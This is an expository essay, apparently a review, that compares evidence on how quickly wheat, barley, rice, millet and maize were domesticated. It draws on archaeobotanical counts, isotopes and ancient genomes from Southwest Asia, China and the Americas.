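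Early cultivators may have noticed non-shattering plants but had no need for them, since people who cut their cereals green lost little grain to shattering. Proponents of the rapid-domestication model also openly regard every cultural change as conscious, which is a strong premise. The balanced set of eight founder crops could equally be what remained after people had tried many plants and given up on most of them. Fuller, Willcox and Allaby (2012), in *Early agricultural pathways*, report such false starts and dead ends, involving many more species than the eight. Arranz Otaegui and Roe (2023) also question whether the eight deserve their special status.

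### What mixed chaff can show

Gopher and colleagues criticize the case for slow domestication for relying on trends pooled from many sites, which is its weakest point. They also object that villagers kept gathering wild cereals after domesticating others, so the mixture in a hearth reflects what people brought home that year and cannot establish the genetic make-up of the crop. Nobody has excavated plant remains from a Neolithic field that would settle the question.

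Emmer has two copies of the shattering gene. When only one works, the top of the ear breaks up and the bottom holds together. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher bred wheat of this kind and examined it under an electron microscope. Spikelets from the top had the smooth scars of wild wheat, while those from the bottom had the torn scars that specialists take as a sign of domestication. A single plant can therefore leave both kinds of scar, which complicates the use of scars to identify domesticated wheat.

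Such plants also grow wild. The team found emmer in Israel that still held two to five spikelets on each ear more than two months after ripening, and they saw extensive stands of half-ears on Mount Gilboa in April 2021, after a few days of extreme heat. Fully non-shattering wild emmer is far rarer. One botanist reported a single plant on the same mountain in 1974, and the team has looked for others for twenty years without success. The half-shattering stands make their model more plausible because observant foragers could have noticed them. People could have started with such a stand, which would have been a usable crop, and picked up the second mutation later.

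It also means that the harvest date can alter the count. People who cut a half-shattering stand early collect both kinds of spikelet, while those who cut it late find mostly the tough lower ones. Wear on sickle blades shows that harvests shifted from green to ripe over the Neolithic, so some of the apparent evolution in emmer could be due to later harvesting.

This probably undermines a good part of the emmer evidence for slow domestication, which was thin to begin with. The effect on barley is much smaller, because barley lacks emmer's two-copy mechanism and has the fullest record of slow change. The paper reports that some barley crosses also produce partly brittle ears, but it does not show that such plants were common in early fields. Weather or late harvests would make the proportions vary from year to year, but they could produce a rise over more than a thousand years only if their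 effects ran in the same direction throughout.

*A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* cites a figure of about 36 per cent domestic-type scars in barley from Ohalo II, against around 10 per cent in modern wild barley, and treats it as support for very early cultivation. If the Ohalo figure reflects genetic change, that change later reversed, because barley from several villages more than eleven thousand years younger is wild. It seems at least as likely that a moderate share of domestic-type scars is poor evidence of either cultivation or genetic change.

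Nevali Çori, a village inside the core area at the right date, offers a direct test of the one-event model. At most a third of its identifiable wheat chaff was of domesticated type. Gopher and colleagues can answer that the wild pieces came from gathering, or that the village dates to the very start of the change. Both replies are possible, but they make the model hard to refute. They also don't explain why wild-type chaff remained common across the region for another thousand years if farmers already had a wheat that was easier to thresh. The one-event model has to attribute most of that delay to slow adoption rather than slow evolution of the plant, and a villager would have seen much the same gradual change under either account.

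### Genomes with several wild sources

Early studies of DNA markers favoured a single region of origin, tracing both einkorn and emmer to the Karaca Dağ mountains in south-east Turkey, inside the core area. *Multiregional origins of the domesticated tetraploid wheats* (2020) describes how the evidence for emmer became more complicated as researchers added more wild plants and other kinds of marker. One study proposed two separate domestications, and another found that the crop also had a significant affinity with wild emmer from the southern Levant.

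*Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model* (Civáň, Ivaničová and Brown, 2013) found that domesticated emmer shares ancestry with wild populations from every part of the wild range, and concluded that crossing between crops and wild plants after domestication could not explain so much mixing. *Dispersed emergence and protracted domestication of polyploid wheat* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the genomes of 386 wheats in blocks of five million DNA letters to identify which blocks shared a recent ancestor. Six lineages of wild emmer accounted for just over half of the ancestral types in the domesticated wheats.

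Barley fits the idea of a single core area less well than any other crop. The 2025 barley study drew on 682 modern plants and 23 ancient grains, and found that all five wild populations contributed to the crop. The southern Levant, the northern Levant and Central Asia each supplied 20 to 27 per cent of the genetic segments the researchers could trace. Of the two main non-shattering mutations, one has its closest wild relatives in the southern Levant and the other in the north. Gopher and colleagues concede that barley is an exception to their rule of single origins.

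A crop with several source populations could still have been domesticated quickly. Wang and colleagues describe wheat domestication as protracted, but the sequence they reconstruct begins with the shattering genes, which reached fixation in the first step from wild to domesticated emmer. Softer husks and free-threshing grain came later, and a block of DNA linked to rust resistance became nearly universal only in modern cultivars. Gopher and colleagues would call everything after the first step crop improvement, and the wheat genomes fit that view quite well. The single founding population inferred in the barley study may likewise have acquired its varied ancestry before it spread.

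Genetic dates cannot replace dated chaff as evidence of when domestication happened. The barley study puts the origin of the southern non-shattering variant at about 25,000 BC, but its researchers allow that the variant may have stayed rare in wild stands for thousands of years before anyone favoured it. The genomes are therefore strong evidence against domestication in a single place, but much weaker evidence against a single short episode of domestication in each of several places. *Early agricultural pathways* also disputes the core area on archaeological grounds, because its survey of site dates indicates that domestication was under way earlier outside the area than within it.

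### Why archaeologists thought people farmed wild cereals

Proponents of the slow account have usually also held that people cultivated wild cereals throughout the centuries when the ears were changing. Researchers have inferred such pre-domestication cultivation at more than a dozen sites across the Fertile Crescent, mainly from large grains and the seeds of field weeds.

The argument that larger grains indicate cultivation depends on tillage, which buries some seeds more deeply. A larger seed has more reserves with which to reach the surface, so farmers who dug their plots every year would unintentionally favour plants with larger grains. Experiments have not supported this, but many archaeobotanists continued to treat plump grains from PPNA villages as a sign of farming. Weeds seemed to offer independent support, because a plant that thrives in disturbed ground and has no obvious use probably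 came in with the harvest from a field. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* extended this reasoning to Ohalo II, more than ten thousand years before the PPNA.

Gopher and colleagues consider the weed argument circular, because researchers who expect early fields will classify ambiguous seeds as weeds and then cite those weeds as proof of fields. Many identifications reach only the genus, and one genus can include both weeds and useful plants. Their logic is sound, but Gopher and colleagues may overstate how many of these seeds people gathered deliberately. *Re-analysis of archaeobotanical remains from pre- and early agricultural sites* compared individual samples with the places where excavators found them, and could confidently identify relatively few of the wild plants as food.

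Alexander Weide and colleagues found a way to score samples of ancient seeds by the traits of their species, without first deciding which species were weeds. *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic*, from the University of Oxford, describes how they surveyed the plants growing among wild cereals between the northern Negev and the Galilee, and compared them with those of tilled fields. The most useful trait for telling the two groups apart was the length of the flowering season. A plant that flowers for months can recover and set seed after someone has dug up the ground, while one that flowers briefly sets no seed that year. Among perennials, the ability to regrow from broken roots also matters.

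When Weide and colleagues scored plant samples from some of the oldest villages in Palestine and Syria, the plants matched those of untilled grassland. They infer that people lived off such grasslands for more than a thousand years after settling down. Critics have questioned the method's reliability, and Weide and colleagues answered one published challenge in a 2023 letter in *Nature Plants*.

The Oxford announcement goes further and states that these cereals were not cultivated in arable fields. That is fair if "arable" means tilled. But cultivation also includes sowing and tending. Because the test detects digging, it would miss people who scattered seed on a riverbank or kept gazelle off a stand of barley without breaking the soil.

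*A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* reports that people at Chogha Golan, in the foothills of the Zagros mountains in Iran, harvested wild barley for almost 2,000 years without non-shattering ears becoming established. Domesticated emmer then came to dominate the cereals by about 7850 BC, and all the wild grasses declined. The review could not establish whether anyone there ever cultivated the barley, which may simply have flourished on the disturbed ground around the village. The long standstill and later rise of a different, domesticated crop also fit what Gopher and colleagues would expect away from the core area.

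### Sharara and el-Hemmeh

The most careful test so far comes from two sites 25 km apart in the Wadi el-Hasa, a valley in southern Jordan. Jade Whitlam and colleagues published it in August 2026 as *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*. Sharara was a PPNA hamlet on a rocky slope above the valley. El-Hemmeh, upstream on a river terrace, had separate PPNA and late PPNB villages. Archaeologists had already inferred cultivation at the PPNA village from its large barley grains, supposed weeds and some torn scars.

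The team classified the scars on barley and emmer ears, measured 228 barley grains, analysed the carbon in 143 individual cereal grains, and applied Weide's model to the weeds.

The carbon isotopes in a plant indicate how much water it had while growing. Plants take up proportionally less carbon-13 than carbon-12, and the difference is larger when they have plenty of water. In modern barley, it is above 18 parts per thousand when the plant is well watered and below 17 when it is short of water.

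| | Sharara, PPNA | El-Hemmeh, PPNA | El-Hemmeh, late PPNB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barley ears | Wild | Wild | Domesticated |
| Mean grain breadth × thickness (mm) | 1.91 × 1.25 | 2.40 × 1.64 | 2.47 × 1.77 |
| Mean carbon-13 discrimination in barley (parts per thousand) | 17.0 | 15.9 | 16.8 |

All three groups of barley included some grains small enough to be classed as wild and some large enough to be classed as domesticated under the usual thresholds. An archaeobotanist could not have told from the el-Hemmeh grains alone which village had the domesticated crop.

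Part of the variation in grain size came from water. At el-Hemmeh, larger grains tended to have grown in moister conditions, and differences in water statistically account for about a quarter of the variation (r² = 0.24). The same tendency appeared at Sharara but was too weak to be significant. Plants with the same genes can grow differently in different conditions, which biologists call developmental plasticity. Wild barley growing beside a stream can therefore produce grains as plump as those of cultivated barley without any inherited change.

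Water cannot explain the difference between the two hamlets, because Sharara had the wetter barley and the smaller grains. Whitlam and colleagues suggest that its barley belonged to a local strain adapted to dry ground and inherited its small size. That seems reasonable, but it limits what they can claim for plasticity. Three-quarters of the variation at el-Hemmeh has some other source, and heredity may account for much of it. Nobody can infer cultivation from a large grain alone, since wet ground, an inherited local difference or cultivation could each explain its size.

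The weed seeds suggest that the ground was not tilled in the PPNA. Nine PPNA samples had enough seeds to analyse, two from Sharara and seven from el-Hemmeh, and eight of them fell clearly among untilled habitats. The ninth fell within the range for tilled ground but overlapped with modern untilled stands, and it was probably a mix of plants from several sources. The sample is small and comes from one valley. No late PPNB sample was good enough to analyse, so the method has not yet shown when tillage began at el-Hemmeh.

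Whitlam and colleagues propose a looser kind of pre-domestication cultivation, in which people protected stands from grazing animals, occasionally resowed them, and harvested from both wet and dry places. Irrigation on any scale is unlikely because the barley was too short of water. They also suggest that better growing conditions first produced larger grains, which led people to interact more closely with cereals. In their account, non-shattering ears then evolved, followed by inherited increases in grain size. El-Hemmeh supports the middle of this sequence better than the end, since barley was only a minor crop in the later village and its grains were still not significantly larger.

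### Slow change without a thousand years of ploughing

The dispute mixes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that non-shattering ears took a long time to become universal. The second is that people were farming fully, with annual tilling and sowing, throughout that period. The chaff supports the first claim, with the reservations above about emmer and pooled sites. The weeds now count against the second claim for the PPNA.

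The first claim may even be easier to understand without the second. Suppose people resowed from their own harvest only one year in twelve, and each sowing favoured non-shattering plants with a selection coefficient of 0.05. Averaged over the twelve years, the log-odds of non-shattering would rise by about 0.004 a year, which is the rate in the barley counts. The real figure would be lower, because an untended stand would lose some of its non-shattering plants between sowings. But occasional sowing over a very long period could leave the same chaff as continuous farming under very weak selection, and counting scars will not distinguish the two.

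Gopher and colleagues' objections imply that they would accept gradual domestication if closely dated layers from one continuously occupied village showed the ears of its own crop changing little by little. They name Çayönü and Cafer Höyük in Turkey, Jerf el Ahmar in Syria and Jericho as long sequences that their opponents have not used in this way. Their opponents would have reason to reconsider if a crop in the core area went from almost wholly wild to almost wholly domesticated within a century or two, and the domesticated form appeared later at sites further out. Weed samples from before and after the change in the ears would show whether regular tillage came first.

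Nevali Çori, Jerf el Ahmar, Mureybet and Abu Hureyra are among the best places to look for evidence, but reservoirs have flooded them, and researchers can now work only with what the excavators saved. Ancient DNA could show whether a crop evolved on the spot or arrived from elsewhere, but the oldest wheat DNA that Gopher and colleagues cite, from Turkey, dates to about 6450 BC, about two thousand years after the domestication event they propose.

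## Rice and millet in China

The slow domestication of wheat and barley could have had causes peculiar to Southwest Asia, so China provides a separate test of whether domestication was slow. People there domesticated rice along the Yangtze and two kinds of millet further north, thousands of years before western crops such as wheat reached Gansu in the north-west. The best record for rice comes from the lower Yangtze, in and around Zhejiang province. The sites there lie within about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly a fiftieth of the area covered by the wheat and barley sites, which reduces the risk of mistaking the spread of a crop for its evolution.

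Rice also has a shattering scar, on the small spikelet base where the husk around each grain joins the stalk. In wild rice, a complete layer of cells separates there as the grain ripens, leaving a smooth surface. Domesticated rice forms only part of that layer, so threshing tears the joint. Stripping unripe grain from a wild plant also tears the joint, which complicates counts of domesticated rice.

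### Husks in the clay at Shangshan

Shangshan, a village site in Zhejiang, gives its name to the region's earliest Neolithic culture. *文旅新探｜上山博物馆* (2026), a Xinhua report on the new museum there, dates the site to about 9450–6650 BC and counts 24 known sites of the culture. Charred rice is so scarce at Shangshan that the museum's most prized exhibit is a single grain 3.7 mm long.

The potters mixed rice husks into their clay, and some archaeologists proposed early on that the rice was domesticated, based on the shape of the grains in the clay. Grain shape is a poor guide to domestication, and the claim started a long dispute. A member of the team that later scanned the pottery recalls in *当一粒种子被重新看见* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) that critics asked what proportion of the spikelet bases were non-shattering.

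In *MicroCT analysis reveals insights into the beginning of rice domestication* (2024), An, Zhang and colleagues used micro-CT, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, to count 184 impressions of spikelet bases inside pottery. According to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers use CT scanning to trace origins of rice domestication* (2024), all 184 came from two sherds, and 12 per cent were of the domesticated type. A newspaper article by a team member gives "at least" 12 per cent. In an earlier conference abstract, *MicroCT Analysis Reveals Beginning of Rice Domestication in the Lower Yangtze Valley* (2024), An dated the start of domestication to between about 8050 and 7050 BC.

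The team takes 12 per cent as a sign that domestication was under way because wild rice should produce almost no non-shattering bases. Fuller and Weisskopf (2011), in *The Early Rice Project*, expect gatherers to bring home only wild and immature bases, since non-shattering plants multiply only where people resow their harvest. The size of the Shangshan grains and the form of their bristles also suggested domestication.

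The figure is uncertain. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 per cent, and the two sherds may contain waste from only one or two harvests. The result also depends on how well the team could recognise unripe grain from its impression in clay.

The next count in time comes from Huxi, a Shangshan-culture site of about 7050 to 6450 BC. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* (Zheng, Crawford and colleagues, 2016) classified 126 spikelet bases from the site as 77 wild, 38 intermediate and 11 non-shattering. The non-shattering share, 8.7 per cent, is too close to the Shangshan figure to show an increase with samples of this size. Either selection was extremely weak at first, or some of the non-shattering bases at both sites came from ordinary wild plants.

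Using an electron microscope, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the Huxi bases, including smooth ones, had an incomplete separation layer, whereas wild rice has a complete one. This is better evidence than the count. Some heritable change had therefore probably happened by 6450 BC, even if the 12 per cent at Shangshan is too high.

The Shangshan figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier estimates of when selection began. Before the scans, Allaby and colleagues had extrapolated that the first non-shattering rice mutants appeared between about 11,400 and 10,800 BC. If 12 per cent of the crop was already non-shattering in 8000 BC, a selection coefficient of 0.001 would mean that selection began in about 17,500 BC, during the last ice age. People may have been gathering wild rice by then, since a phytolith study described by the Chinese Academy of Sciences dates the first gathering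 to about 22,000 BC. But gathering alone gives non-shattering plants little advantage, and a background of torn scars is a simpler explanation for the 12 per cent.

Rice was only one of the grasses that people ate at Shangshan. *Barnyard grasses were processed with rice around 10000 years ago* reports that residues on the stone tools came mostly from barnyard grass, with smaller amounts from acorn and water chestnut.

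### Three centuries at Tianluoshan

Archaeologists have a much better sample from Tianluoshan, the waterlogged remains of a village near Hangzhou Bay where people lived from about 5000 to 4300 BC. Fuller, Qin and colleagues recovered more than 2,600 rice spikelet bases there. In *The Domestication Process and Domestication Rate in Rice* (2009), they found that the share of domesticated-type bases rose from 27 per cent in about 4900 BC to 36 per cent in the middle layers and 39 per cent by about 4600 BC, while the wild and immature types both declined. Over the same period, rice rose from 8 to 24 per cent of all plant remains, and the seeds of field weeds also increased.

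This is the closest archaeologists have to the single-village sequence that critics of slow domestication ask for, but it covers only twelve percentage points of the change. Villagers could also have raised the share of non-shattering rice by acquiring seed from neighbours whose rice shattered less, so the rise does not prove that the crop evolved locally.

Zheng and colleagues classify 49 per cent of the Tianluoshan bases as wild and conclude that non-shattering rice was already dominant by about 5050 BC. Much of their disagreement with Fuller's group concerns unripe grain, which Fuller's group counts separately and Zheng's earlier work included with the domesticated type. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the exact ratio is disputed, but both groups describe a long process.

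Rice was present in Shandong, some 800 km north, by about 6050 to 5750 BC. This is an objection to the later date, because people who valued the plant enough to carry it that far had perhaps domesticated it. But Fuller and Weisskopf point to Chinese historical records of wild rice growing in Shandong as late as the tenth century AD, so the early grains may have come from local wild stands.

### A slow start and a faster middle

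Ma, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple indicators of rice remains and the process of rice domestication*, compiled the published counts for the region:

| Site | Approximate date | Domesticated-type bases |
|---|---|---|
| Huxi | 7050–6450 BC | 9% |
| Kuahuqiao | 6050–5050 BC | 21% |
| Tianluoshan, earlier layers | 5050–4550 BC | 28% |
| Tianluoshan, later layers | 4550–4050 BC | 36% |
| Majiabang | 4550–3850 BC | 97% |
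| Xiaodouli | 3850–3350 BC | 96% |
| Maoshan, early phase | after 3350 BC | 86% |
| Liangzhu | before 2350 BC | 75% |

They estimate that the share rose 20 points in the 2,000 years up to the earlier Tianluoshan layers and 57 points in the next 1,500. Even constant selection adds the most percentage points when about half the plants have the trait, so the faster rise does not by itself show that selection became stronger. Measured in log-odds, which avoid this distortion, the change was about two and a half times as fast in the second period (about 0.0018 per harvest) as in the first (about 0.0007).

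Allaby and colleagues inferred selection coefficients from pairs of sites, as they did for wheat and barley, and found a sharper peak. They estimate a coefficient of about 0.001 before 5500 BC and above 0.003 between 5000 and 4500 BC, peaking at 0.0033 around 4750 BC. Selection then weakened, and domestication ended between about 4000 and 3500 BC. The Tianluoshan percentages alone imply only about 0.0018 in the supposed peak centuries. Part of the difference may arise because Allaby and colleagues left out immature bases. The increase in selection looks more secure than the height or exact date of the peak.

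They also carried over their assumption of 98 per cent self-fertilisation, although wild rice crosses more often than wild wheat or barley. With more crossing, a recessive non-shattering gene occurs more often in plants that have only one copy and still shed their grain. Selection would have had to be stronger than estimated to spread the gene at the same speed, especially while it was rare.

Selection on rice in China, like selection on barley and einkorn in Southwest Asia, started weak, strengthened to a similar level and then eased. The same researchers used the same method on both regions, which could exaggerate the similarity, but simple calculations also give selection far below one per cent in both. Fuller and Weisskopf estimate that rice domestication took nearly 3,000 years. Counting from Shangshan gives about 4,000. People in the two regions had no known contact but took similar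 lengths of time to domesticate a wetland grass and several dryland ones, which makes it harder to attribute the slow pace to local circumstances.

Ma and colleagues connect the faster stage with small paddy fields, which became common after about 4550 BC and kept the crop apart from wild rice. Genetics may also have contributed. Several genes affect shattering in rice, and Zheng and colleagues infer from the anatomy of the scars that the mutation with the largest effect, in the gene *qSH1*, was absent at Huxi but present by about 5050 BC. Nobody has confirmed this with ancient DNA from both sites. New harvesting tools are a less likely cause, because *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports wear from reaping rice on tools used at Shangshan and nearby Hehuashan long before the change sped up.

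The table also shows that domestication progressed unevenly across the region. Rice at Majiabang was almost entirely non-shattering when only about a third of the spikelet bases at Tianluoshan were of that type. Some villages may have finished domesticating their rice and passed the seed on to others, in which case the later part of the regional curve partly reflects the exchange of seed.

Unlike in wheat and barley, the share of domesticated-type spikelet bases in rice did not settle at 100 per cent. Fuller and colleagues note that it can be as low as 70 per cent even in fully domesticated rice, because weedy rice infests the fields. Allaby and colleagues suggest that irrigation worsened the infestation by giving wild and weedy rice more places to grow.

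Ma and colleagues prefer a total of about 6,000 years because one of their indicators, the number of scale-like marks on silica bodies from rice leaves, did not stabilise until 2650 to 2350 BC. But they note that the marks vary with how farmers flood and drain the fields. The indicator probably reflects irrigation as much as inherited change, so 3,000 to 4,000 years is the better figure for domestication.

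### From side dish to staple

At Tianluoshan, fragments of acorn and water chestnut shell still outnumbered rice remains, and the villagers fished and hunted deer. At Caoxieshan in Jiangsu, rice dominated the plant food by about 4000 to 3800 BC, and Fuller and Weisskopf found no acorns or water chestnuts. More than 70 per cent of the rice spikelet bases there were of the domesticated type. In this region, people came to depend on rice at roughly the same pace as it was domesticated, whereas in some other places domesticated plants remained a minor food for thousands of years.

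The fields at Caoxieshan were small oval hollows, some less than two metres across, which let farmers control water and soil closely. Probable paddies at Hanjing, further north in Jiangsu, are older. Archaeology Magazine's *Neolithic Rice Paddy Found in Eastern China* (2016) describes plots there of less than nine square metres from about 6000 BC, and *Environmental landscape and subsistence strategy of the Shunshanji Culture* places them midway between a natural wetland and a managed field.

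Some early rice farming was on a larger scale than gardening. *Changes of Neolithic subsistence in south Hangzhou Bay coast, eastern China* reports an 8-hectare paddy at Shi'ao, near Tianluoshan, in about 4750 BC. People must have put a lot of labour into it while much of their rice still shattered. China Daily's *Feeding the wonder of our origins* (2021) lists fields there from 4700 to 4500 BC, 3700 to 3300 BC and 2900 to 2500 BC, so people did not farm the site continuously.

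Estimates of when the transition to rice farming was complete differ by more than a thousand years. The barnyard grass study places the full establishment of rice-based economies between 4550 and 4050 BC. *Early evidence for beer drinking in a 9000-year-old platform mound* puts about 5,000 years between the first cultivation and the intensive farming of the Liangzhu culture, which began around 3350 BC. Forest clearance supports the later date because, according to Fuller and colleagues, it proceeded only gradually after about 4000 BC. But settled life came early, when most rice was still wild in form. Soon after 7050 BC, some Shangshan-culture villages covered more than 10 hectares and had ditches and permanent storage.

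### Millet in the north

Northern farmers relied on foxtail and broomcorn millet, small-grained cereals that tolerate dry ground. Archaeologists have found little evidence of when the ears stopped shattering, so they cannot track the domestication of millet as they do that of rice. Fuller and colleagues infer from the widespread use of cultivated millets that domesticated forms existed by about 6050 to 5550 BC.

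Millet use began much earlier. At Donghulin, a site in the hills west of Beijing, excavators found fourteen charred grains of foxtail millet and one of broomcorn, with shapes that suggest domestication was complete or under way. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) dates the grains to about 8250 to 7800 BC, based on tree seeds from the same deposit. The oldest directly dated millet that the paper cites is from around 5650 BC, so the Donghulin grains need to be dated directly before they can count as strong evidence.

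Eating millet, like eating maize, raises the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in human bones, so this ratio can be used to check what people ate. Scientists express it as a deviation from a standard, in parts per thousand. The people of Donghulin, who lived between about 9050 and 7250 BC, had values between −20 and −19, which Yang and colleagues interpret as evidence that they ate some millet or similar plants but mainly other foods. At Sitai and Dengcaogouliang, two sites north-west of Beijing, the values were between −14 and −11 by about 5950 to 5350 BC. Millet had become a major food there well over a thousand years before rice became dominant at Caoxieshan. Forest clearance in the millet region began only around 3050 BC.

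Such a change in diet could mean that farmers had moved in from elsewhere. To test this, Yang and colleagues analysed the genomes of three people from Donghulin and two from each of the later sites. They measured how many genetic variants each group shared with other ancient populations of northern China and Siberia. Each of those populations was about as close to the Donghulin people as to the Dengcaogouliang people. This would be expected if the later group descended from the earlier one, or from its close relatives, with little outside mixing. The Sitai people had 70 to 80 per cent of their ancestry from the same local population and the rest from populations related to those of Mongolia and Lake Baikal.

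The results fit local people taking up millet better than they fit a migration of farmers, at least in this part of the north. Seven genomes are a small sample, and another team has argued that one of the Donghulin individuals belonged to a deeply divergent lineage. Yang and colleagues attribute that result to lower-quality data. They also have no local genomes from before people ate millet, so they cannot tell whether the first people to eat it descended from earlier foragers in the area.

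A population can change its diet within a few generations, so genetic continuity does not show that the change was slow. One skeleton from Yumin, a nearby site of about 6450 BC, suggests that the final shift to dependence on millet may have been fairly quick. The person was closely related to the Sitai people but had a carbon ratio like those at Donghulin. If this person was typical, people in the area ate little millet for some 1,500 years after the first grains at Donghulin, then came to depend on it within about 500 to 1,100 years.

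## Maize and other crops in the Americas: from first planting to staple food

People in southern Mexico had domesticated maize by about 6700 BC, but the earliest good evidence that anyone lived mainly on it dates from about 2000 BC. In eastern North America and northern Peru, the gap between the first crops and signs that people relied on them is about two thousand years. On the lower Yangtze, by contrast, people came to depend on rice at roughly the pace at which they domesticated it.

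### Why early maize was a poor staple

Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass of the lowlands of south-west Mexico. A teosinte ear shatters when ripe and has two rows of seeds, each sealed in a hard case. A maize ear holds together and usually has many more rows of bare kernels. The oldest traces of maize are starch grains and phytoliths from the central Balsas valley. Mexico's oldest directly dated cobs, from Guilá Naquitz cave in the highlands of Oaxaca, are about 2,400 years younger.

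Maize had reached the north coast of Peru by 4800 to 4500 BC, according to *The role of farming and fishing in the rise of social complexity*, so it must have been a crop in Mexico well before people left the cobs in the cave around 4300 BC. Counting from those cobs would halve the estimated time between first growing maize and depending on it.

*Multi-isotope analysis of mammal bones* (Somerville, Casar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first maize cobs provided little food. Of the three earliest from Guilá Naquitz, two had only two rows of kernels and the third had four. Maize reached the Tehuacán Valley, a dry highland valley in the state of Puebla, around 3450 BC. Most of the early cobs there had eight rows, but some genes that affect the starch were still in their wild form. In Messenger News' *Researcher traces corn through animal bones* (2026), Somerville says the lowest cobs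 in the valley's caves are about an inch long and the cobs get bigger towards the top.

Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation*, estimate that a cob from between 4000 and 3000 BC had about 24 kernels. They calculate that 875 to 1,300 such cobs would have yielded 2.1 to 3.2 kg of maize, or about 2.4 g of grain each. An adult getting 2,000 kilocalories a day entirely from this maize would have had to eat well over 200 cobs a day, or more than 80,000 a year, so people had good reason to treat it as a supplement.

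Larger cobs had appeared by the time maize became a staple. At El Gigante, a rock shelter in Honduras, archaeologists have directly dated 30 cobs to about 2450 to 2075 BC. These had 10 to 14 rows of kernels and overlapped in size with much later cobs. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use from El Gigante rockshelter* infers that maize was productive enough to be a staple by about 2450 BC.

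Part of the improvement may have come from crossing with a second kind of teosinte, which was adapted to cool, dry conditions. Maize in the Mexican highlands interbred with this plant between about 4050 and 2050 BC. Geneticists examined more than 1,000 domesticated maize genomes and found the plant's DNA in all but one, a specimen from Peru dated to about 3550 BC. UC Davis' *A Mixed Origin Made Maize Successful* presents the cross as part of the reason maize became a staple across the Americas. The timing fits, but a gene that helps a plant survive in the highlands does not necessarily make its cobs bigger.

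### Deer, rabbits and dogs in the Tehuacán Valley

To learn what the climate was like when people in Tehuacán took up maize, Somerville and colleagues analysed 101 rabbit bones and 79 deer bones from ten sites. Both animals eat local plants, so their bones reflect the surrounding vegetation. Many grasses and cacti leave proportionally more carbon-13 in bone than trees and shrubs do. Oxygen isotopes in bone mineral reflect rain and humidity, and nitrogen isotopes in collagen, the main protein in bone, tend to rise in hot, dry conditions. The team got usable mineral from 176 bones but usable collagen from only 81. They used 94 radiocarbon dates to assign the bones to nine phases.

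The carbon values fell steadily after the ice age. In rabbits, the mean dropped from −5.5 parts per thousand in the oldest phase to −10.4 in the Abejas phase (about 4350 to 2600 BC), when maize arrived. Oxygen values were also lower than in the very dry phase of about 7950 to 5950 BC. The valley had become wetter, with more trees and shrubs. Somerville and colleagues suggest that these changes helped partly domesticated maize succeed in the highlands.

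Other climate records from the region also indicate a wet period, so that finding seems sound, but it explains less about when people began growing maize. The Abejas phase lasted 1,750 years, and the bones cannot show what the weather was like in the century when maize arrived. The valley had also begun getting wetter more than a thousand years earlier. The rain probably made maize growing possible without being the reason people started.

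Maize then stayed a minor food. The paper places the intensification of farming "several centuries later", but its chronology implies a much longer delay. The first strong evidence of settled farming comes from a phase that began around 1300 BC, more than 2,000 years after the first cobs. Large settlements with monumental buildings followed between 850 and 300 BC.

The archaeologist Robert Rosenswig proposes that a drought between about 2250 and 1850 BC ended the delay. In his model, wild food was failing, so part-time growers planted more maize and selected harder for high yields, and their numbers grew quickly once the rains returned. The Tehuacán bones can hardly test this because the team had just one rabbit jaw from the phase that includes the drought. *180 Bones Put Tehuacan’s Early Maize Farming in a Wet Spell* (2026) rightly stresses this weakness. In the next phase, the rabbit bones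 suggest dry conditions and the deer bones suggest wet ones.

A companion study measured the same isotopes in 20 dogs. Dogs eat people's scraps, so their bones roughly reflect their owners' diet. Guarino (2026), in *The story of maize, written in bones*, summarises the result by saying that maize gradually became more important over some 3,000 years. If that period began with the first cobs in the valley, the rise continued until about 450 BC, long after villages had appeared.

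Twenty dogs over 3,000 years average one per 150 years, and sudden changes at different times in different villages could produce the same gradual trend. Maize in the diet is also hard to measure at Tehuacán because cacti and wild grasses have similar carbon ratios, so a dog that ate many grass-fed rabbits could look like a maize eater. Dogs from before farming would provide a baseline, but Somerville told Messenger News that dogs do not appear in the region's archaeological record until people start farming.

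### Human diets in Belize

The human evidence from Belize is clearer, because maize was the only abundant plant of its isotopic type there. *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas* (Kennett, Prufer and colleagues, 2020) analyses 52 radiocarbon-dated skeletons spanning the past 10,000 years, from two rock shelters in the Maya Mountains. People who died before about 2750 BC show no clear sign of eating maize. Between 2750 and 2050 BC, maize made up about 30 per cent of the diet of some individuals, and after 2050 BC it made up more than 70 per cent, as it did among later Maya farmers.

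In UC Santa Barbara's *The Roots of a Staple Crop*, Kennett calls the middle centuries a transitional period. They lasted 700 years, or about 28 generations. Nearly 4,000 years separate the first domesticated maize in Mexico from the first clear sign of maize in these skeletons, so the final move to dependence took much less time than the period leading up to it.

However, the figures cover only maize. Squash, manioc and most other tropical crops have the same kind of carbon ratio as wild forest plants, so the isotopes cannot show how much of their earlier diet people grew. Some of the added maize could have replaced other crops, in which case the move from wild to cultivated food was less sudden than the move to maize.

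The population changed as well. *South-to-north migration preceded the advent of intensive farming in the Maya region* reports DNA from 20 people buried in the same two shelters. Everyone in the sample from after about 3650 BC had more than half their ancestry from migrants related to present-day Chibchan speakers of Costa Rica, Panama and Colombia. The migrants arrived at about the time of the first clear evidence of forest clearance and maize growing in the region. But the first skeletons that indicate a diet of about 30 per cent maize date from some 900 years later, so the newcomers apparently also lived mostly on other foods for centuries.

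Some people in Belize were getting about a third of their food from maize up to 500 years before Rosenswig's drought began, and the larger cobs at El Gigante probably predate it too. The drought therefore did not start the shift to maize, though it may have hastened the last part, at least in the highlands.

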